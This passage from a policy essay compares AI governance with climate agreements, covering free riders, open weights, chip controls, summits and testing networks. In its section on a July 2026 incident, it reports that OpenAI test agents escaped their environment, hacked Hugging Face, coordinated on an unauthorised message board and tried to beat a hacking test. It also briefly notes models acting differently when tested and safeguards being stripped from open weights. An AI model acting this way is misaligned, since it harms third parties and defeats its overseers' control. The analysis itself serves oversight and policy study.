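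This difference matters for proposals to vote on AI standards. Majority rule would prevent a state with a small share of the world's AI industry from holding up a reporting format or testing method that most governments wanted. It would do much less to stop the United States from blocking a binding limit on frontier models. American officials have already threatened tariffs over foreign digital rules, and they would have as much reason to threaten them before a vote on AI as they did before the vote on shipping. Supporters would need a majority large enough to survive defections and a way to protect the governments most exposed to American pressure.

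## Does a missing state matter as much for AI as for greenhouse gas emissions?

If a great power can refuse a binding limit under any voting rule, other governments need to know how much they could achieve without it. They could achieve quite a lot on greenhouse gases, because each tonne they don't emit stays out of the air whatever the absent country does. People who worry about AI, however, often assume that one careless country could undo everyone else's caution. Whether they are right depends on how countries' efforts combine.

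### Sum, weakest link and best effort

The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described three ways in which separate efforts can produce a shared benefit. In the first, the efforts add up. In the second, called a weakest-link problem, the smallest effort sets the level for everyone, as when water comes over the lowest stretch of a dyke. In the third, only the largest effort counts, as when several teams look for a vaccine and the world needs just one that works.

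Suppose three states put 9, 5 and 2 units of effort into protecting everyone:

| | Sum | Weakest link | Best effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three contribute | 16 | 2 | 9 |
| The state giving 2 stops | 14 | 0 | 9 |
| The state giving 9 stops | 7 | 0 | 5 |

When the smallest contributor stops, the world loses an eighth of its protection if protection is the sum of all contributions, all of it if the smallest contribution sets the level (the weakest-link rule), and none of it if only the largest contribution counts.

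In a table reproduced by AI Impacts (2016), a research project on the future of AI, Scott Barrett classed limiting climate change as a matter of total effort, eradicating a disease as a weakest-link problem, and stopping an asteroid as a single best effort. To eradicate smallpox, for example, health workers had to stop it in every country, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, long after rich countries had eliminated the disease. Barrett also had a category for benefits that exist because states refrain from something, such as using nuclear weapons. A limit on training frontier models would belong in that category.

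*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) applies all three rules to different parts of AI safety. Common testing standards need broad participation, basic monitoring has to exist wherever anyone develops or uses AI, and a breakthrough in proving that a system is safe could come from a single laboratory. A missing state does little harm to the search for such a breakthrough, since it can use the result like everyone else.

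Even rivals have reason to share some of this work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) compares such sharing to Boeing and Airbus cooperating on aviation safety, and suggests that competitors could work together on methods of verification and risk evaluation while revealing little of value to each other. But Blomquist and colleagues point out that safety research can also make a system more capable. A better understanding of how a model reaches its answers, for example, might help its developers both control it and build a stronger one. A government that sees AI as a contest may keep such a discovery secret.

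Hirshleifer also found that people contribute closer to the ideal amount under the weakest-link rule, where the smallest effort sets the level of protection, than when contributions are added together. When they are added, a free rider still enjoys almost all of what the others provide. Under the weakest-link rule, each member "has a veto on the total", but a member that uses it also lowers its own protection. Each absence therefore does more harm, but each country also has a stronger reason to take part. For AI, this incentive only helps if governments believe that their own carelessness endangers them.

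### How much a large emitter takes away

If a state producing 15% of the world's emissions refuses any limit while every other country halves its own, world emissions fall by half of 85%, or 42.5%. Full participation would have cut them by 50%, so the willing countries achieve 85% of that cut without the holdout.

Some of that cut may be lost to leakage, the movement of a restricted activity to places where the restriction does not apply. For example, a steel mill inside the agreement might close and a mill outside might take over its orders. Economic models of carbon limits in rich countries typically put leakage at 5 to 25% of the reduction. At 15%, emissions in this example would fall by about 36% instead of 42.5%.

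Emissions add up, but the damage may not grow in proportion to them. If an ice sheet begins to collapse once warming passes a certain point, the last few tonnes matter much more than the ones before. Suppose the world had to cut emissions by 45% to stay below that point. The willing countries would reach only 42.5%, so the absent state would decide the outcome. Nobody knows exactly where such thresholds lie. *One bad apple spoils the barrel*, a paper on shared goods with uncertain thresholds, cites work by Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg which found that this uncertainty greatly reduces the chances of success.

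A large country's absence can also discourage the countries that stayed, so the political damage can exceed its share of emissions. Tech Policy Press' *After Paris* argues that the United States essentially scuttled the Kyoto Protocol's aim of capping emissions by failing to ratify it. That is too strong on the arithmetic alone. If each industrialised country had promised a 5% cut, losing the United States, which produced 36% of their emissions, would have reduced the joint cut to 3.2%. But when Canada announced its withdrawal in 2011, its environment minister complained that the protocol did not cover the United States or China.

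### Ten developers and one outsider

The next example is invented, and its percentages are not estimates of any real danger. Ten developers each have a 2% chance a year of causing an AI disaster that harms the whole world. Safety rules cut this to 0.2% for any developer they bind. Without rules, the chance that all ten get through a year safely is 0.98 multiplied by itself ten times, or 81.7%, which leaves an 18.3% chance of at least one disaster. The same method gives the other figures:

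| Situation | Chance of a disaster in a year |
|---|---|
| No rules | 18.3% |
| Rules bind all ten | 2.0% |
| Rules bind nine, one stays outside | 3.8% |
| The outsider rushes, and its own risk rises to 5% | 6.7% |
| Three of the nine move to the outsider's country | 8.9% |
| The nine relax to 1% each to keep up with the outsider | 10.5% |
| The outsider publishes its model, and twenty groups run it at a 0.5% risk each | 12.9% |
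| All ten work from the outsider's country | 18.3% |

The third row is more encouraging than the usual warnings suggest. Rules that miss one developer in ten still remove 89% of the risk that complete rules would remove, slightly more than the 85% in the emissions example. The developer outside the rules accounts for more than half of the remaining risk, but it is still worth having the other nine follow them. However, everyone reacts by moving, racing or copying, and that undermines the result.

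The example assumes that the developers are equally dangerous and that their disasters are unrelated. The second assumption matters a great deal. Suppose instead that they all use similar methods, and that each year there is a 2% chance that those methods produce a system nobody can control. Any developer without safeguards would then cause a disaster, so ten unprotected developers are no more likely to cause one than a single unprotected developer. Binding all ten reduces the risk from 2% to 0.2%, but binding nine leaves it at 2%, so this is a weakest-link problem in which one outsider cancels the whole benefit. Real developers hire from the same pool of researchers and read the same papers, so the truth probably lies between the two versions.

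Hirshleifer's point about incentives also holds in these numbers. A developer that adopts the rules lowers the joint risk by 1.5 percentage points if nobody else follows them, and by 1.8 points if the other nine already do. Its own care is worth slightly more when the others are careful, so their care would give a developer that feared the disaster no reason to relax.

Competition may well outweigh this. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, a model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues, suggests that closely matched rivals are especially dangerous, and that spending on safety can increase the total risk if it encourages developers to release immature systems sooner. In the table, a race that raises each of the nine from 0.2% to 1% does more harm than the outsider alone.

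### Copies

Unlike coal, which can be burned only once, software is a non-rival good, meaning that one person can use or copy it without leaving less for others. A model that one company spent heavily to train can run in many places for the cost of the computers.

AI model files are small enough to copy and send easily. DeepSeek-R1, whose weights are open, has 671 billion parameters. At one byte each, they take up about 700 gigabytes, which fits on a single hard drive and takes about an hour and a half to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Anyone who has open weights can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and the original developer cannot correct the copies or switch them off.

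Like an AI model that has spread, carbon dioxide is hard to take back, because part of every tonne stays in the atmosphere for centuries. But a state outside a climate agreement adds only its own emissions to the total, while a state outside an AI agreement that lets a dangerous model spread makes every user of that model a possible source of harm.

How much this matters depends on how far behind the copies are. Finke uses a 2026 estimate that the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by about seven months. Most of the strongest open-weight models now come from Chinese companies, so open models are probably at least that far behind the American frontier. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four to seven months, as the United Nations panel reports, a model seven months behind would manage tasks about 30 to 50% as long as the leader's. Even with that gap,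 an ability that only one laboratory has today could be available for anyone to download next year.

Defenders can use those months. If a closed model turns out to be good at finding weaknesses in software, its developer can help other companies repair them before an open model with the same skill appears. A shorter lag leaves less time for repairs, and this approach doesn't work for dangers that have no fix.

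The ease of copying models is another reason to doubt that the absent state is the main problem. A government outside the agreement does not need its own frontier developer if a company inside it publishes its model weights or fails to protect them from theft. If an agreement required nine developers to test their models but let any of them publish the weights, it could spread more capability than a tenth developer outside it would ever have produced.

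### A small number of producers

Every country emits greenhouse gases. China produces roughly 30%, the United States a little over a tenth, and other countries more than half. But only a few countries have companies that can train a frontier model.

For most countries, absence matters less for AI than for emissions. If Indonesia or Brazil refused to join a climate treaty, the treaty would immediately cover less of the world's emissions, but refusing a limit on frontier training would have no effect until a developer worked there. The absence of the United States would weaken a limit on frontier training far more than a climate treaty, because the country produces a little over a tenth of the world's emissions but has about three-quarters of the known computing power.

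Blomquist and colleagues warn that describing AI safety as everyone's responsibility, when so few produce the danger, could make the leading companies and governments less accountable. They also note that one powerful country can sometimes supply a shared benefit alone because it gains enough to justify doing so. An American rule requiring careful testing would reduce a large part of the risk even if no other government copied it, though the companies it bound would complain about rivals it did not.

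### Developers that move

In the invented example, relocation causes the worst of the outcomes with rules in force. Blomquist and colleagues call this "regulatory flight", and Chesterman also expects companies to look for more permissive jurisdictions. An AI developer seems easier to move than a steelworks, because its most valuable assets are its staff and files, and it can rent computers in a country where none of its employees live.

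Still, all ten would struggle to move. Countries other than the United States and China have about 10% of the known computing power, so their existing data centres could not accommodate the companies using the other 90%. Those companies would have to build new data centres and buy chips that members of the agreement could refuse to sell them. They would also need to persuade researchers to emigrate and investors to accept the loss of customers at home. If they rented computers in member countries instead, they would again be subject to the agreement's rules.

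Governments can also regulate what their people do abroad. Since 2022 the United States has required its citizens, wherever they work, to get a licence before helping to make certain advanced chips in China. A similar rule for training frontier models would stop an American laboratory from escaping its duties by opening an office in another country.

There is little evidence about relocation yet, because no country has imposed limits that would make a leading developer want to leave. In the example, the yearly risk is 8.9% when three of the nine have left, more than double the figure with one outsider, and each further departure makes those who stay more worried about losing. A small country that cannot train a frontier model today could become important by hosting developers.

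### Measuring carbon and measuring computation

A government can estimate most of its country's carbon dioxide emissions from records it already keeps. Officials multiply the amount of coal, oil and gas the country burns by the carbon content of each fuel, and other governments can check the result against trade statistics. Emissions from farms, forests and leaking gas pipes are harder to measure, but nobody has to judge whether a particular tonne from a power station is dangerous.

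Christoph (2026), in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, thinks computing power can play the same part. Data centres meter and bill for it, down to the hours a customer uses each chip. He proposes that a regulator cap the total calculations developers may use in high-stakes training and sell permits under that cap. Independent evaluators would assess each developer, and a safer one would need fewer permits for the same work. For illustration, a run of 100 units would need 80 permits with a risk multiplier of 0.8 and 150 with a multiplier of 1.5. Developers could trade permits, and random audits with rising penalties would discourage cheating.

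The multiplier is the clever part of the plan and also the weakest. Computation does not harm anyone by itself, so without a multiplier the scheme would treat a careful developer and a reckless one alike. But setting the multiplier requires somebody to judge how dangerous a model is, which a meter cannot measure. Two countries would argue over that judgement, whereas they could not argue over the carbon in a litre of diesel.

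Christoph concedes that "compute is not harm" and expects developers to try to split a large training run into pieces that each stay under the threshold. He is also encouraged by the EU's carbon market, which began with too many permits, and prices crashed. Regulators later tightened it, and emissions from the sources it covers have fallen by about 47% since 2005. Other policies and cheap renewable power contributed to the fall, but the market shows that regulators can improve a badly designed limit once it is in use.

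Behaviour is harder to measure than computation. A test may reveal that a model can do something dangerous, but finding no dangerous behaviour is weak evidence that the model will never do anything dangerous. Foreign governments would also have to trust that the model they tested was the one in use. A missing state therefore leaves outsiders uncertain about both how much its developers are training and what the resulting systems will do.

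### The reward for staying outside

A country that ignores a climate agreement saves the cost of cleaner energy and can sell some goods a little more cheaply. These advantages are real, as Barrett's model of free riders assumes, but they seldom change the balance of power, whereas many governments think that leading in AI might change it.

*Why AGI is not like climate change*, an essay on a personal website, models the difference as a two-player game. In climate policy, each player does best over a long period if both cooperate. In AI, each state gets 3 if both cooperate on safety but 4 if it alone defects, so it is tempted to defect. The essay also gives humanity a score of 4 if both cooperate, 2 if one defects and 1 if both do. The first defection lowers humanity's score by two points and the second by one, so by this scoring a single missing state causes most of the harm.

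The author chose those numbers, so they express a belief but do not prove it. It is also rather generous to assume that governments take a long view of climate change, since politicians who face an election in two years often put cheap fuel first. A player who thought an AI race could kill everyone would not give victory a score of 4. The reward for staying outside depends heavily on how dangerous a government thinks the technology is.

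The essay argues more convincingly that everyone can watch a fishery collapse, but competitors largely can't see a laboratory's lead or a flaw in the way its model behaves. A government might leave an AI agreement on mere suspicion of cheating, whereas it might stay in a climate agreement for years while a neighbour cheats, because the damage comes slowly and the evidence accumulates.

### At the border

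Since January 2026 the EU has applied a carbon charge to imports such as steel, cement and aluminium. The charge is meant to match what European producers pay under the EU's carbon market, so there is less advantage in making the same goods in a country without emissions limits. It can be enforced at the border because the goods are heavy and importers have to declare them.

A country can regulate access to AI services, as the EU does through the AI Act, and it can order app stores, cloud companies and banks to stop dealing with a company that breaks the rules. These measures work much less well for models with open weights. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop handling Italian users' data, and DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian app stores, but the model's weights remained online, where anyone in Italy could download them.

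The two measures also protect against different things. The carbon charge is meant to keep production from moving abroad, because emissions do the same harm wherever they occur. Control over market access can keep a dangerous product away from a country's own citizens, which helps against bad medical advice or fraud. But a rich country that has closed its market to an outsider is still exposed if one of the outsider's AI systems escapes its developer's control, or if a criminal uses one to attack the rich country's hospitals from abroad.

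### Time

Chesterman contrasts climate change, a slow crisis on which scientists largely agree, with AI, which moves fast and lacks that consensus. This difference in speed affects what a missing state can do while the others try to persuade it to join.

The world emits roughly 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, which adds less than 2% to everything people have emitted since 1850. That causes serious extra warming, yet a government that joins an agreement a year late faces nearly the same problem. But at the pace the United Nations panel reports, the leading AI systems can manage tasks three to eight times as long a year later. A test written for last year's models may miss what the new ones can do, and a state that joins a year late would be joining an agreement that already needed revision.

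Mistakes with AI may also be harder to learn from than mistakes in climate policy. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, point out that nobody can improve the safeguards after a catastrophe from which humanity does not recover. Climate negotiators have had three decades to learn from failed targets and have applied some of the lessons. Supporters of early AI rules cannot assume they will have as long, though people who doubt that AI could cause such a catastrophe will see less reason to hurry.

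### Chips, data centres and power

Although AI models are easy to copy, training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips in buildings that use as much electricity as a city. The International Energy Agency, cited by Christoph, estimates that the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 and could use more than 945 by 2030, roughly as much as Japan uses. Satellite images can show the buildings, and electricity companies know who is drawing the power.

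Governments can count advanced chips and refuse to supply them. Hatz describes several proposals that treat these chips much as the nuclear powers treat enriched uranium, as a scarce input that others need and find difficult to make. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) adds that the hardware supply chain is global, so countries would probably have to cooperate to verify compliance.

A rough estimate shows how strong this hold can be. If H100 chips run at half their top speed, 100,000 of them could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 23 days. An outsider with only 1,000 would need more than six years. The larger site would draw around 140 megawatts, which is hard to hide, while the smaller one would draw about 1.4 megawatts, no more than a large office building.

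Withholding chips becomes less effective as methods improve. If the computation needed halved every year, after three years the outsider with 1,000 chips could match that run in under ten months. Finke expects better training data to help as well. Withholding chips therefore only delays an outsider, and the delay gets shorter unless the limit becomes tighter.

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI is harder to keep away from others than nuclear technology. Controlling uranium is more reliable than controlling chips, because every new bomb needs more fuel, while a trained model can be copied without more training. But running the copies also takes chips. Someone with a stolen model and a few machines could use it, but probably could not run thousands of copies at once, so chip controls still limit the scale of the harm after a model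 has leaked.

Control over chips would constrain China less if it succeeds in building its own chip industry, and would do little to constrain the United States, whose main suppliers have chosen to cooperate with it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for developers worldwide. No customer had asked for the attack, and no government had allowed the agents onto its market.

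Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an autonomous AI system that carried out the whole attack, reaching some internal data and several credentials used by the company's services. The company had found no sign that the agents had altered its public models. It detected and analysed the attack largely with its own AI.

The attack was bigger than it first looked. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports findings by METR, a research institute that tests AI systems. About 700 agents took part directly over six days, and about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. The agents were trying to work out how to get past a standard test of hacking ability. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* article on the company's technical report says that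 this behaviour had emerged in OpenAI's research environment in May, more than two months earlier. It adds that OpenAI blamed a failure of alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intend) as much as a failure of security.

These findings come partly from OpenAI, the company responsible. It asked METR and another group, Redwood Research, to investigate, but only for 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Outsiders have to rely mainly on OpenAI for information about the weeks in which the behaviour developed.

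Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York, so this was not strictly a cross-border attack. But the agents reached it over the internet and could have reached a company in Paris or Nairobi the same way. If they had tampered with a popular model, developers in dozens of countries could have downloaded it before anyone noticed. The damage seems to have been limited, and it would be a mistake to treat the incident as a small version of a global disaster. But it does show that an AI system can harm outsiders before its developer releases it, when rules about products on the market do not yet apply.

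Software without AI has done more damage across borders. In May 2017 the WannaCry program locked more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and forced British hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea. The program spread using a technique that the US National Security Agency had developed and then lost to hackers. An isolated country with very little computing power had done worldwide damage by copying a powerful country's tool. Microsoft had published a fix two months earlier, but many of the victims had not installed it, so the damage also depended on the least careful users.

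Both incidents began with work in the United States. The leading countries have the most capable systems and the tools worth stealing, yet governments that worry about a missing state tend to picture a reckless outsider catching up. An agreement that bound every country except the United States would not have covered OpenAI's test.

### What the climate comparison is good for

The comparison can still be useful despite the differences above. Hatz argues that a historical case can help policymakers even when it differs greatly from AI, because they can learn from why an old remedy would fail. Most people who compare AI with climate change do not claim that the two problems work the same way.

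Some writers use the climate comparison to show that binding agreements are possible. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* answers the claim that great-power rivalry rules out an AI treaty by pointing out that governments have concluded treaties on carbon emissions, which also divide them. This is a fair reply, but the Paris Agreement's self-chosen targets would suit AI badly, because a developer that chose its own safety level would be hard to distinguish from one with no rules.

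Tech Policy Press argues that disagreement among experts about AI is a poor excuse for waiting, since governments at the first UN climate conference, in 1995, pressed for binding commitments years before there was a strong scientific consensus. *Governing the unprecedented* adds that people who work on climate change have spent years studying how early choices become hard to reverse and how a system can change suddenly at a tipping point. Both ideas apply to the publication of open weights, where one company can make the decision for everyone.

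Climate policy also offers a way to divide the work among states. Developing countries feared that limits on emissions would keep them poor, so the UN climate convention included the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which the Kyoto Protocol gave countries different duties. Blomquist and colleagues report hearing similar fears about AI safety rules. They also report a criticism of the climate regime, that agreements made in the name of a common good can let powerful states impose their own terms.

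Giving countries different duties would suit AI well, because they differ so much in what they could do wrong. Those with frontier developers could accept limits on training, rules on testing, and inspections. A country without any could promise not to host a developer that had left another country to avoid these rules, or resell chips to one. Most governments would give up little by promising this today. They would give up more once a company had offered to build a data centre in their country, so the best time to ask for the promise is before such an offer.

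## Can safety standards spread without an agreement among governments?

A promise not to host developers that are escaping the rules would still need each government's consent. Many people who work on AI policy hope for progress that needs less consent. They say that testers, engineers and companies can agree on common methods while diplomats argue, and that others will copy the methods that work. How much these methods protect people depends on whether developers have to follow them, whether anyone checks that they do, and whether the methods reach developers in other countries.

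### Four summits

Since 2023 governments have held a series of summits on AI, each ending in a declaration.

| Summit | Who endorsed the text | What it said on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | The most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | 27 countries and the EU, including the United States but not China | Governments would work on thresholds for severe risks |
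| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China but not the United States or the United Kingdom | AI should be "safe, secure and trustworthy", among other aims |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 89 countries and two international organisations, including the United States, China, Russia and the United Kingdom | It is important to understand AI's "potential security aspects" |

The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration for different reasons. Vance objected to excessive regulation. *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation* reports that the British government found the declaration unclear on governance and too weak on national security. A separate Paris statement on military AI got less support, with only 26 of the 60 countries backing it.

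The United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration, even though Kratsios used that summit to reject global governance of AI. The official text, AI Impact Summit (2026), lists the United States as number 86 among the endorsers, China as number 15 and Russia as number 65. The totals in news reports differ because some countries joined late. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported 88 endorsers, and ANI's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported 91 three days later. The 91 include the EU and a UN agricultural fund.

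The United States had little reason to refuse to endorse the New Delhi declaration, which uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never mentions "safety". The declaration "takes note" of most of the initiatives it mentions, a diplomatic phrase for acknowledging something without supporting it. Between Bletchley and New Delhi, the number of endorsers more than tripled while the content on dangerous models almost disappeared, much as the trade-off between depth and breadth would predict.

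The companies' promises changed in a similar way between the Seoul and New Delhi summits. In Seoul, sixteen developers, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish the level of risk at which they would stop developing or releasing a model. The New Delhi pledges concern data on how people use AI and testing in more languages, although Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes them as safety commitments too. The Seoul promise had some effect, as in 2025 twelve companies published or updated frameworks for setting such limits. The frameworks cover different risks, and each company decides whether it has reached its own limit.

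### A scientific report that governments cannot edit

The Bletchley summit also commissioned the International AI Safety Report, a regular review of the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do and what might go wrong. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. More than 100 experts contributed to *International AI Safety Report 2026* and had full discretion over its content, while 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026).

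Governments approve the summaries of the UN climate panel's reports line by line, so any of them can hold out for softer wording. No government has that power over the International AI Safety Report, but this also makes the report easier to disown. The US Department of Commerce had its name on the 2025 edition. In 2026 the United States commented on drafts and then declined to back the final version, as the report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, confirmed. It is unclear whether the United States disliked the findings or wanted to avoid another international commitment. It had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization the month before.

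The report came out anyway, with China among its supporters. It found that some models behave differently when being tested, which makes test results less reliable. Participants in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues thought that separate international forums had begun to describe the same risks, partly because of this report and the one by the UN's scientific panel. Shared evidence can therefore spread without American support, though it does not oblige developers to act.

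### The network of testing institutes

Ten governments launched a network of national AI safety institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China has never been a member. International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) describes the members as "technical organisations". NIST, the American standards agency, expected them to harmonise their methods and avoid duplicating work.

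The institutes first jointly tested Llama 3.1, Meta's open-weight model. They checked its general knowledge, its performance in several languages and its tendency to make things up when summarising a text. A later exercise tested whether AI agents leaked sensitive information or helped with fraud and hacking. Anyone can test an open-weight model, but institutes need a company's cooperation to examine a closed one before release.

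In December 2025 the group dropped the word "safety" and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British institute had already replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name, and the American one had dropped the word. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes the network's new name as a response to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The name probably also made it easier for the Trump administration to stay, because measuring a model doesn't commit anyone to limiting it.

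The United States stayed in the network, and the work continued. When members met in Seoul in July 2026, they had just completed their first guidance on good practice, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by Britain's AISI. The guidance explains how to choose a test, make results comparable and bring out a model's full abilities. A tester who gives up too early on the last of these may wrongly report that a dangerous ability is absent. The guidance is meant to complement an American document, so US methods are spreading through the network even as Washington rejects global governance.

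This is the best evidence that safety practices can advance even when talks between governments stall. But the guidance is for outside evaluators and does not require developers to give them access.

### When Washington asked companies to keep models from British testers

The British institute depends on voluntary agreements with developers, nearly all of which are American. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. The White House had reportedly asked the companies to hold the models back until it completed a review. In a letter published that month, the institute said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model.

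The US government then reversed its position. Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*, relaying a Telegraph story on 11 October, says that American developers could again share models with the institute before release. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* quotes the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirming tests of the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not name the other models, and British ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely.

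The story rests largely on unnamed sources, but if it is right, a reluctant United States interrupted shared testing without a vote, a treaty or even a formal order. It could do so because the cooperation was informal and the developers are in its territory. Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

### Reporting to the G7 and talking at the UN

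The G7's reporting framework is named after the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan started in 2023. Companies answer a common set of questions about how they manage risk, and the OECD publishes the answers. According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the first round, in 2025, produced 25 reports. The common questions let readers compare developers' claims, but the companies write the reports themselves, so readers cannot easily tell whether the claims are true.

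The version launched on 28 May 2026 has simpler forms and separate questions for companies that build models and those that only use them. OECD (2026) lists more than 50 organisations that promised to report, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral, as well as the Paris transport operator and a preparatory school. Google, Anthropic, Meta and the leading Chinese developers were not on the list. Google and Anthropic reported in the first round, so they may do so again without pledging to.

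Digital Watch's *G7 digital and technology ministers agree on priorities* reports that the ministers welcomed the revision. The leaders left it out of their June texts, but they called for safer digital services for children and for moving from separate national rules towards a common framework. G7 governments can still agree on AI rules when the subject is child protection, which few politicians want to be seen opposing.

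All 193 UN members could take part in the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July, alongside companies, researchers and campaign groups. When the process was launched a year earlier, CSIS had thought American opposition cast doubt on its future. The United States sent working-level officials, and a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, spoke about adoption and economic growth. The EU warned against a race to the bottom. In Tanner and colleagues' discussion, some participants saw the meeting as the first real chance for poorer countries to influence AI governance, while others found it abstract. The meeting set no standard for developers, which was outside its mandate.

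### How technical standards bodies reach a decision

A standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, begins as a proposal from a national standards body or a committee. A large committee accepts the work only if two-thirds of the participating members who vote agree and at least five promise to supply experts. The experts write a draft, the committee comments on it, and national bodies then vote on the result. The usual timetable is about three years.

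These organisations also aim for consensus, but they define it differently from the diplomats in Geneva. For them, consensus means that no important group keeps up its opposition on a substantial point, and it "need not imply unanimity". A determined country can slow the drafting by raising objections, which the committee has to try to resolve, but it cannot block the final vote alone.

A single state has more power to block a standard at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, so the choice of body matters here too. When a proposed standard has regulatory or policy consequences, a government at the meeting can prevent its approval by objecting.

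An ISO standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. World Trade Organization rules extend the reach of such standards, because members normally have to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards. But their requirements are often modest. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems, and outside auditors can certify compliance. A company could be certified and still train a very dangerous model, because the standard doesn't limit a model's capabilities.

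Setting standards can be slow even when no reluctant great power has a vote, as on the European committee writing AI standards for the AI Act. Tanner and colleagues report that the European bodies approved the committee's first standard in the summer of 2026, more than a year after the Commission's original deadline.

Rival standards may be the more serious danger. In July 2026 a Chinese government research institute launched an initiative inviting organisations worldwide to pool methods for testing AI models. The institutes' network, which has no Chinese member, is writing guidance on similar questions. Participants in Tanner and colleagues' discussion thought the two countries might split over standards for AI agents. Each could then spread its own methods among its partners, and a developer that passed one side's tests might not be comparable with developers tested by the other.

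### Early access to American models

The United States has been more active on AI safety at home than its speeches abroad suggest. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, invites developers to give the federal government up to 30 days of access to an advanced model before release. It puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the civilian cybersecurity agency in charge, while NIST, which houses the government's AI testers, is only consulted. Tanner and colleagues point out that the order never directly mentions testing.

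By early August, US officials had completed a framework for testing AI models' hacking ability. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that this came weeks after rogue agents had breached companies. In September, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the administration had still not published the framework. Other governments cannot copy the standard until they have seen it, although some secrecy about hacking tests is sensible.

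The order also focuses on the weeks before release. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them, so access just before release could have come too late.

The government also has testing agreements with five American developers, separate from the order. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) says the centre that does the testing receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The centre had no permanent leader by November and had stopped publishing its research, and former officials said the White House had asked staff to report informally to it. Unpublished test results may still lead a developer to fix a fault, but they give foreign governments little to rely on.

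The word "voluntary" also understates Washington's power over these companies. Tanner and colleagues mention that the government held up the release of Fable 5, an Anthropic model, in the summer of 2026. The government can evidently restrain a frontier developer when it wants to. Several members of Pax Silica, the American-led supply chain group, wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American models.

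### The White House accord

On 29 September, after the summer's incidents, the heads of six companies signed a one-page accord with Trump. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) sets out its four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models during training and use, including for hacking and for help with biological or chemical weapons.
- An internal team makes sure the monitoring works and fixes problems.
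- An outside auditor assesses both.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports.

Unlike the June order, the accord covers training. It has no legal force, and says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the steps into law. The companies hire their own auditors. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates that the White House and the companies set on 3 December. The companies are to have an auditor by 31 December and minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have the board committees meet by then too.

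The accord has already had an effect. In November OpenAI cited it when announcing agreements with four outside evaluators (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire). According to IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the evaluators can see source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. That is far deeper access than a government gets from a completed questionnaire. Apollo, for example, will study whether a model could secretly work against its developer and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. But California had also just sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control" in 80 incidents, so the accord was probably not the company's only motive.

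All six signatories are American, so the accord does not cover any Chinese developer. It could still protect people elsewhere, because a fault that an auditor finds during training never reaches the model's foreign users. The signatories also promised to "meet regularly to establish standards", which could make them a private standards body. Crowell & Moring warn that this may cause antitrust problems, and plaintiffs have already sued the companies, alleging that they coordinated to slow AI development.

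### Laws in New York, California and Illinois

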